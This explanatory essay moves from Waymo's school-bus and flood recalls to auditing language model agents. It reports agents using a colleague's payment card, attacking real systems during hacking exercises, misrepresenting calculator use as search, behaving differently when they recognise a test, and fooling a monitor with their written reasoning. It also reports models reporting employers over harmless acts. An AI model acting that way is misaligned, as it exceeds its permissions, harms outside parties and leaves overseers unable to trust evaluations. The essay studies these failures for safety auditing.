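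On 17 November 2025, Waymo finished installing a software fix to stop its vehicles from illegally passing school buses. Austin's school district reported five more incidents that month after Waymo's software changes (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents from 12 and 14 January 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after the fix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

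Waymo responded that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

Waymo and NHTSA also define the failure differently. Waymo's recall concerns cars that stop or slow down for a bus and then move on too early. In its investigation, NHTSA counts any case in which a car passes an extended stop arm or a bus that is about to load or unload, is doing so or is just finishing, whatever the cause. Waymo could therefore eliminate the cause it found and still have failures that NHTSA counts.

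According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the flooded-road recall began with one event on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo on a 40-mile-per-hour road detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove on. The car had perceived the hazard but responded wrongly. That same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. As of its May filing, the company was still developing a permanent remedy.

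### Restricting where the car drives

Keeping cars off a road narrows the ODD, which changes what the developer has to show. Waymo couldn't show that its cars reliably avoid closed freeway lanes. With freeways excluded, it only has to show that the cars stay off freeways, which doesn't depend on how the driving model would respond to a row of cones.

Some restrictions are much easier to enforce than others. A map is enough to keep cars off every freeway, and an evaluator can check location records for violations. Avoiding only the closed lanes requires knowing where they are, and a road crew can close a lane early or move its cones without telling anyone. The 6 November update was meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closures, and its failure three days later shows how weak such a measure can be. The flood restrictions are in between in difficulty because they depend on predicting where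 water will collect.

A restriction also has drawbacks. Cars still meet roadworks on city streets, and trips that would have used a freeway now take streets with more pedestrians and junctions. The developer also stops collecting driverless experience of the situation its cars need to handle. Potter reports that Waymo still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can record what the cars would have done at each closure, as long as the specialists note why they took over.

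Reopening freeways to Waymo's cars could take a lot of evidence. The California DMV wants Waymo to show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and has given no timetable. By the 3/n rule, supporting a rate below one closed-lane entry per 10,000 closures takes about 30,000 closures without an entry. Test cars that passed 100 different closures a night would need 300 nights. A target of one in 1,000 would take 30 nights, but at that rate a large fleet would enter closed lanes several times a week. Waymo will therefore probably have to rely partly on simulation, and to show that simulated closures cause the same mistakes as real ones.

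### Deciding when to reopen the argument

An indicator needs a measure of exposure as well as a count of failures, because a growing fleet will have more incidents even if its cars are improving. Take the claim of fewer than one entry per 10,000 closures and a fleet that comes to 5,000 a week. At the claimed limit, the fleet averages 0.5 entries a week, and the chance of three or more in one week is

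1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5²/2) = 1.4%.

Reopening the safety case after any week with three or more entries would cause a false alarm about once every 70 weeks. If the true rate were five times the limit, this rule would trigger within about two weeks on average. The calculation treats entries as independent, so entries from three cars at one closure would have to count as one event.

Some events are serious enough to reopen the safety argument the first time they happen. Waymo did this for the flooded road, restricting driving the same day. In Phoenix, the committee began its review nine days after the first car drove into roadworks, and five more cars did so in that time. A rule suspending freeway driving after one entry into active roadworks might have prevented those five, if Waymo had noticed the first one quickly enough. Such a rule would also sometimes halt the service because of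 a fluke.

Engineers could also get earlier warnings by tracking how often cars merge late, brake hard beside cones, ask remote staff for help or find a closure missing from the map. Each of these measures bears on a particular claim in the safety case. More closures of unfamiliar kinds would weaken the claim that unlisted kinds are rare, while a track test that disagrees with its simulation would weaken every claim that depends on the simulator. A new city, a new vehicle generation or the first winter in a snowy region should also prompt a review before anything goes wrong.

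Reported incidents give only a minimum count. When NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation of Waymo in October 2025, it inferred that earlier incidents were likely from a single incident and the fleet's roughly two million miles of driving a week. The Austin school district alone has since documented 19 violations. Waymo's own monitoring worked in this case, finding an event on 22 September that led to no citation. The company decided on a software fix on 30 October, more than five weeks later.

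### Testing each new release

The school-bus fault shows the need for regression testing, which is repeating earlier tests after every change to check that nothing has got worse. The release changed how the cars predict other road users' behaviour, and the fault appeared because an older feature acted on those predictions. The new predictions could have scored better on average when tested separately, but finding the fault required a closed-loop test in which a bus stayed stopped long enough for the car to decide that it was in the way.

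Releasing the software to a few cars first would probably not have been enough to find the fault. The 12 citations came over about seven weeks and roughly 14 million miles, or one per 1.2 million miles. If 5% of the fleet had driven the new release for two weeks, it would have covered 200,000 miles, with an 85% chance of no citation. Waymo's monitoring also catches events that nobody cites, so the chance of a warning would have been higher than 15%. But a fault this rare is much easier to find in simulations of school buses.

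Regression results should list the scenarios whose outcomes changed as well as the total number of failures. Suppose the old version fails 20 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one fails 15. The new version may have fixed five failures and caused none, or fixed 17 and caused 12 new ones. The totals are the same, but in the second case the engineers need to look at 12 scenarios that the car used to handle.

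A new release invalidates only part of the safety case. The list of closure types and the estimate of how many are missing describe the roads, so they remain valid as long as the routes and roadworks stay similar. A ban on freeway driving also still holds after a model update if the software that enforces it hasn't changed. The simulated merges, the search for failures and the paired track tests depend on how the policy behaves, so the developer has to repeat them.

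## Applying these methods to language model agents

A language model agent carries out tasks over many steps by calling software tools, and like the household robot it accepts any instruction its users can write. Suppose a company gives an agent access to staff email, program code and the web, and asks an auditor whether its tests are good enough. Unlike a camera frame, a short request can recur word for word, but a whole task rarely repeats. If the agent takes 50 steps and at each one opens one of only ten possible emails, files or web pages, there are 10^50 possible sequences.

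Suppose also that this agent sometimes uses a colleague's access when its own isn't enough to finish a task, and that no one has discovered this fault. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found similar behavior in training. In a simulated task, Claude Mythos 5 had no payment card of its own and decided to buy a ticket with a colleague's, reasoning that it was only in a sandbox (a closed test environment).

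### Declaring what the agent may do

For an agent, the operational design domain is a declared list of tasks, tools and permissions. For example, an agent might be allowed to answer customers' emails, edit one code repository and read public web pages, but not to spend money, delete accounts or log in as anyone else. The tasks are vague, since "deal with this complaint" could cover many different actions, but the permissions can be exact because ordinary software enforces them. If a different agent should only email colleagues, the mail server can reject every message it addresses outside the company, and none will get through however the learned model behaves. A ban on freeway driving limits a self-driving vehicle in the same way.

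A limit on an agent's permissions has to work as described. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents that happened while it was testing Claude models on hacking exercises. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet accessible, and the models attacked real systems. An auditor therefore has to test the permissions themselves, separately from the model.

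The agent also needs to know the limits. The instructions in those exercises didn't list which systems were in scope. Anthropic later re-ran one of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, from around the point where it had found a real company's website, and changed what the model saw:

| Change | Runs in which the model acted on the real site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
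| A notice from the site that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A firm note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

These percentages are consistent with 48 runs of each version, so the true rate behind the zero could still be as high as 6%. An auditor who varied only how real the site looked would have seen the same behaviour every time. Authorisation was the parameter that mattered, so a scenario description that omitted it would have been incomplete, like one that omitted the angle of the cones.

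### Building classes and forecasts from usage logs

Text logs are easier to sort than driving video. Another language model can read a million past tasks and classify each by the request, the tools the agent used and any obstacles it met. If 2,000 of the classes occur only once, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is 0.2%, so about 200,000 of the next 100 million tasks would be of kinds absent from the log. Because one customer's tasks tend to resemble each other, it is safer to count customers than tasks.

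The classes should also distinguish what the agent did. A class called "travel booking" would group a normal booking with one paid for on a colleague's card. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, rates incidents by how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and by how deceptive it was. The first of these scales would separate the two bookings.

Developers can also use logs to help predict how a new model will behave. OpenAI published an early version of this approach in December 2025, in *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues later published a fuller study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a random sample of real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the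 next response. They use an automated audit to look for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and graders to count the familiar kinds. After release, they repeat the measurements on real traffic to check how accurate the forecast was.

Williams and colleagues argue that this largely reduces coverage to two more manageable problems, sampling enough conversations and making the audit sensitive enough to detect what is wrong in them. The results are encouraging but mixed. In 13 cases, the rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, compared with 7 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

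A much cruder forecast, which assumed every rate would stay the same as for the last model, was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories and no better overall. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had changed a lot, but an auditor doesn't know beforehand which categories those will be.

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues re-ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment, which removes any error from changes in what users ask. Most of the largest errors remained, so those errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. With a perfect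 environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

This is the same simulation-to-reality gap, and it should be wider for the company's agent, because the contents of an inbox or a code repository change as the agent works. Williams and colleagues report promising early results from simulating such tools for agents inside OpenAI. But their main forecasts excluded OpenAI's coding product and its business customers, and used only one regenerated response per conversation, so they are evidence mostly about chat.

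Outside auditors rarely have access to private logs. OpenAI tested public conversations as a substitute, using five of its models to regenerate responses to about 100,000 conversations from the WildChat collection. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on these responses were weaker than those based on private logs, but still informative. However, people use AI differently now from when many of those conversations took place, and public chats don't give a model access to private data that an agent might work with, such as a company inbox.

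### Searching with an automated auditor

Falsification also works well for agents, because a language model can simulate everyone the agent deals with. Anthropic's Petri, an open-source tool released in October 2025, takes this approach. A researcher writes a short instruction, such as "see whether the agent uses someone else's access when its own fails". An auditing model invents a company, writes the messages and makes up the results of the agent's tool calls. It can also return to an earlier point and try a different approach. Another model then scores the transcript for deception and other concerns, which gives the search an objective, as robustness did for the car.

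In Anthropic's first trial, 111 such instructions were enough to bring out deception and attempts to undermine oversight among 14 models. Some models also reported their fictional employers for plainly harmless acts, such as releasing clean water into the sea. They were probably responding more to the story's structure than to any harm in it. Reviewers should therefore check a failure found this way as they would a simulated crash, by asking whether the situation could really occur and what the agent should have done.

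Bloom, which Anthropic released two months later, measures one behaviour at a time. A model analyses a description of the behaviour, writes many scenarios that might bring it out, runs them and scores the results, so developers can compare how often different models show it. To test Bloom, Anthropic planted odd behaviours in ten models. Bloom distinguished nine of them from an ordinary model, which gives a 95% interval of 55% to nearly 100% for its detection rate. In the tenth case, the ordinary model turned out to behave similarly.

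Anthropic included a similar check when it replicated its cybersecurity incidents. It recreated an attack that another company's agents had carried out, and none of its released models followed the same course. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to exploit flaws in its tasks followed that course in 38% of runs. This shows that the test can detect the fault in a model that has it, which makes the zeros for the released models stronger evidence.

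The scores from such searches don't measure how often a model fails in normal use. In another of the recreated exercises, where the only solution was outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. Anthropic cautions that its auditing model tries to bring out bad behaviour and that nobody knows how often such conditions arise in normal work.

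The original test runs allow a rough comparison. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 runs that might have had internet access and found three incidents involving six runs, or one run in 23,500. A random sample of 10,000 of those runs would have missed all six about 65% of the time. The two figures are compatible because the right conditions rarely came together, but some models behaved very badly when they did.

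The search also depends on the judge. Anthropic tried an existing monitor on the original Mythos 5 transcript, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. An auditor should test the judge on transcripts known to be bad, with and without the agent's explanations.

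An automated auditor mostly explores what someone has asked it to explore. Anthropic had plenty of tests and a capable search tool, but before these incidents nobody had thought to try a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

### From ten thousand tasks to a hundred million

Suppose the auditor draws 10,000 tasks at random from the log, runs the agent on them and finds no violations. By the 3/n rule, the violation rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or 30,000 violations in 100 million tasks. Lowering that upper limit to one violation in 100 million tasks would require testing 300 million tasks without finding a violation.

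The limit of 30,000 violations assumes a perfect judge and independent tasks. If the judge detects only half of all violations, the limit doubles to 60,000. If the 10,000 tasks are variations on 200 templates, and tasks from the same template pass or fail together, the auditor effectively has only 200 trials, and the limit rises to 1.5%, or 1.5 million violations.

A simple count also discards information. An agent might misbehave on one task once in a thousand attempts and on another once in a trillion, yet testing will usually show no failures on either. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this difference by estimating each test query's elicitation probability p, the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. When the behaviour is a particular piece of text, they can calculate p, even if it is tiny, by multiplying the probabilities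 the model assigns to each successive word. Otherwise they estimate p by sampling many responses.

They then convert each probability to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and use extreme value theory, as in the extrapolation from near misses. Among the highest-scoring queries, the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed a score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the top of the test sample and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

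If p is written as 10^−k, the straight line means that every tenfold increase in the number of queries divides k by the same factor. Suppose that in the company's tests the worst of 100 tasks typically has a probability of 10^−9 and the worst of 1,000 has 10^−6. The factor is 9/6 = 1.5, which gives these forecasts:

| Number of tasks | Chance of a violation on the worst task |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 10^−9 |
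| 1,000 (measured) | 10^−6 |
| 10,000 | 10^−4 |
| 100,000 | 0.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.7% |

Running each of the 1,000 test tasks once would almost certainly reveal no misbehavior, but a million tasks would probably include one on which the agent misbehaves about once in 60 attempts, or 1.7% of the time. This forecast rate is sensitive to the factor, falling to 0.65% with a factor of 1.4 and rising to 3.4% with a factor of 1.6.

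Jones and colleagues' forecasts held up over increases in queries of up to a thousandfold, for behaviours including helping with dangerous chemistry and choosing power-seeking actions. Going from 10,000 tasks to 100 million is a ten-thousandfold increase, somewhat beyond what they tested. The method also assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries.

Long tasks create another difficulty, because an agent can end up using a colleague's access through countless sequences of actions, and no single piece of text represents them all. The auditor could instead apply the method to one decision, by freezing each task when the agent's own access fails and measuring the probability that its next action uses someone else's.

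Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simpler version of the problem. They fed small language models with one, two or four layers random text from a precisely defined distribution, and asked how often a chosen word fragment would be the model's top prediction. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times to establish the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The methods they compared were limited to 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these events even once.

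One group of methods used importance sampling, which depends on finding inputs that produce the rare output. The other group extrapolates from the model's internal values on ordinary inputs, so it doesn't need to find such inputs. One version splits these values into two parts, assumes that the parts vary independently, and recombines parts from different inputs. The 65,536 inputs then give 4.3 billion artificial combinations, some of which produce the rare output.

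Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. But importance sampling can miss a whole kind of failure, as it did with the flat cones, which is a reason to keep working on the other approach. Neither is ready for the company's agent, because nobody can write down the exact distribution of the agent's inputs, and a violation is a series of actions rather than a single word fragment.

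### Users and attackers who adapt

An attacker who wants a language model agent to leak an email can try one wording after another, whereas road crews don't arrange cones to fool a self-driving car. If a random attempt works once in 10,000 times, an automated attacker who makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Once someone finds a wording that works reliably, other people can copy it, and the rate measured from earlier logs no longer applies.

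The best reply is to report two figures, one for ordinary users and one for attackers. For ordinary users, the auditor can estimate a violation rate from recent logs and update it often. Williams and colleagues found that changes in what people asked between one model and the next accounted for at most about a 2.5-fold error, which is reassuring. For attackers, a more useful measure is how much effort a skilled team needed to break the agent and how much damage the agent's permissions then allowed. The auditor should redo both estimates when the agent gets a new tool, because the tool changes the operational profile as abruptly as moving a fleet of vehicles to a snowy city.

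### Agents that create their own next inputs

An agent's inputs depend on its earlier actions even more than a car's do. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Opus 4.7 spent most of its run failing at its permitted target and turned to the real company only after about 1,800 actions. A test that stopped after 100 actions would have missed this. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but couldn't because of an error in the test software. It then moved on to other people's systems. No tester had planned that scenario, which the model had partly created.

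Agents have one large advantage over cars, which is that an auditor can copy a task at any step and restart it from there as often as needed. This makes multilevel splitting practical. Suppose the agent's access fails in 1% of tasks, it then looks for another way in 2% of those cases, and it uses a colleague's access in 5% of those. The overall rate is

0.01 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 10^−5.

With 2,000 runs at each stage, the auditor would see about 20, 40 and 100 events, which gives a relative error of about 29%. Plain sampling would need about 1.2 million complete tasks to reach the same error. The real error would be somewhat larger, because the second stage would restart from only about 20 different situations.

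Restarting a run partway through also shows how much its outcome depended on luck. In one of the incidents, a research model that Anthropic uses internally realised that its target was real and stopped. When Anthropic re-ran it from that point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time, so the original transcript alone would have given far too good an impression of the model. Mythos 5.1 stopped about 14% of the time from the same point, but it was continuing another model's work, and Anthropic doesn't consider this a reliable guide to how it would act on its own.

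Anthropic is now adding test runs with thousands of steps, tasks that are impossible as stated, and settings with several agents. These tests are expensive, but a suite of short, solvable tasks leaves out the conditions in which these agents went wrong.

### Harm without a benchmark or a limit

Waymo can compare its crashes with those of human drivers, but nobody counts how many times office workers misuse a colleague's access per million tasks. An auditor could pay people to do a sample of the agent's tasks and score their work with the same judge used for the agent. This would give a baseline for common mistakes but not for rare ones.

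Comparing a new model with the previous one is easier, but it can miss a real decline. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, the second without a set of tasks that taught the model to accept failure when something legitimately blocked its way. The second version did slightly worse in Anthropic's tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version more usable, so Anthropic released it. It is now reasonably confident that removing those tasks was a mistake. A more targeted test would probably have shown a clearer difference, since Mythos 5 later did far worse than every other released model in the recreated hacking exercise.

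Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those tests. Without an agreed measure, an auditor has to justify an acceptable rate for each kind of harm separately.

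A rate is also a poor summary when one violation can do almost any amount of damage. A single car crash can kill only so many people, whereas an agent with broad access could delete every customer's records in one step. Suppose the chance that a violation costs more than x dollars is 1/√x. If permissions cap the damage at C dollars, the average cost per violation is

2√C − 1.

With a cap of $10,000, the average cost per violation is $199, so 30,000 violations would cost about $6 million. With a cap of $1 billion, the average rises to $63,245 and the total to about $1.9 billion, and with no cap the average is infinite.

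Past violations would give little warning of the most expensive ones. After 100 violations, an auditor would have about a 90% chance of having seen none that cost over $1 million, although such violations account for about 98% of the expected cost under the $1 billion cap. Limiting what the agent can do is therefore worth more than a modest improvement in the measured rate. This means spending limits, backups the agent can't touch and human approval for deletions, though approval works only if the person reads the request.

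### Agents that recognise a test

Unlike a self-driving car, a language model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes a rise in signs of such recognition from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in some experimental models. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) points out that this recognition has already affected the results of alignment tests.

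An experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on recognising that it was being tested. Hobbhahn describes how Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns in the model's internal activity that are associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more.

Suppose an agent recognises 90% of the auditor's 10,000 tasks as tests and behaves perfectly on them, regardless of how it would behave in real use. Only the other 1,000 tasks are informative, so the upper limit on the violation rate rises to 0.3%, and the number of possible violations rises from 30,000 to 300,000. The auditor usually doesn't know what share of the tasks the agent recognised, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

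Agents can also behave worse in tests than in comparable real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found this in all six models they compared on long tasks where the agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective of the evaluation improved its behaviour substantially, while telling it an incorrect one made its behaviour substantially worse. For instance, a model that mistakes a safety warning for a test of its persistence might well continue despite it.

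peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large effect from one added line. It told the model that the task, which offered an obvious way to cheat, belonged to a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, chosen because it had shown the most telling change in earlier tests, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others. It fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding quite well, because the added line also hints at what the benchmark measures.

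In Anthropic's four incidents, models that had been told they were in a simulation acted on real systems, which is the reverse of the usual worry. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated despite strong evidence that they weren't, and clearer evidence hardly changed its behaviour until that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed it to continue. Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed it had permission.

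In the recreated exercises, every model that did serious harm first wrote, correctly, that something about the situation was fake. The models may be harmless whenever they conclude that the stakes are real, or they may call a situation fake to justify continuing. An obviously artificial test can't distinguish these explanations. A model that treats artificial settings as free of consequences is dangerous if it ever mistakes a real setting for an artificial one.

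The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a related problem when it deliberately left internet access on during a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 36% if the runs were independent. Real connections made the test more informative, but they also allowed the model to affect people outside it, which is a strong argument for using convincing copies of outside systems. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default.

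The best available response to models recognising tests is to build the tests from real traffic. In Williams and colleagues' simulated deployments, models showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely as they do in real use, and much less often than in traditional evaluations. But the logs contain few of the dangerous situations an auditor most wants to examine, and adding those by hand brings back the clues that let models recognise a test. Hsu and Arnesen directly measure the gap between behaviour in tests and in real use, which is the equivalent of paired testing for agents. This works only for situations common enough to occur in both.

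### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is structured as a safety case. It argues that Anthropic's models probably can't do much covertly and that their known misalignment would do little harm. It considers severe, unnoticed misalignment very unlikely if it would show in most situations, and the expected harm low if it would show in only a few. It also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably catch much of the rest. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

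Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

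That last doubt limits how much a clean result can reassure an auditor. Suppose the auditor starts with a 10% probability that the risk is unacceptable, and the company's methods would reveal an unacceptable risk only 30% of the time. A clean result then lowers the probability only to 7%, by the same calculation as for a clean search in simulation.

A developer can soundly argue that a model is safe because its capabilities are too limited to cause harm, just as a vehicle can be too slow to hurt anyone. That argument no longer holds once the developer trains a stronger model, and the auditor then needs the evidence about behaviour that METR found inadequate.

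The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but made no redactions. Examples missing from the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so that part of the public report's argument probably deserves less trust.

Outside evaluators are now getting closer access to AI companies. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents for at least eight weeks, using transcripts and interviews with staff. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce researchers will work inside OpenAI to examine how well the company's evaluations capture deception, manipulation and the exploitation of flawed tasks. With such access, an evaluator could mix known bad transcripts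 with ordinary ones and count how many of the bad ones the company's judges find.
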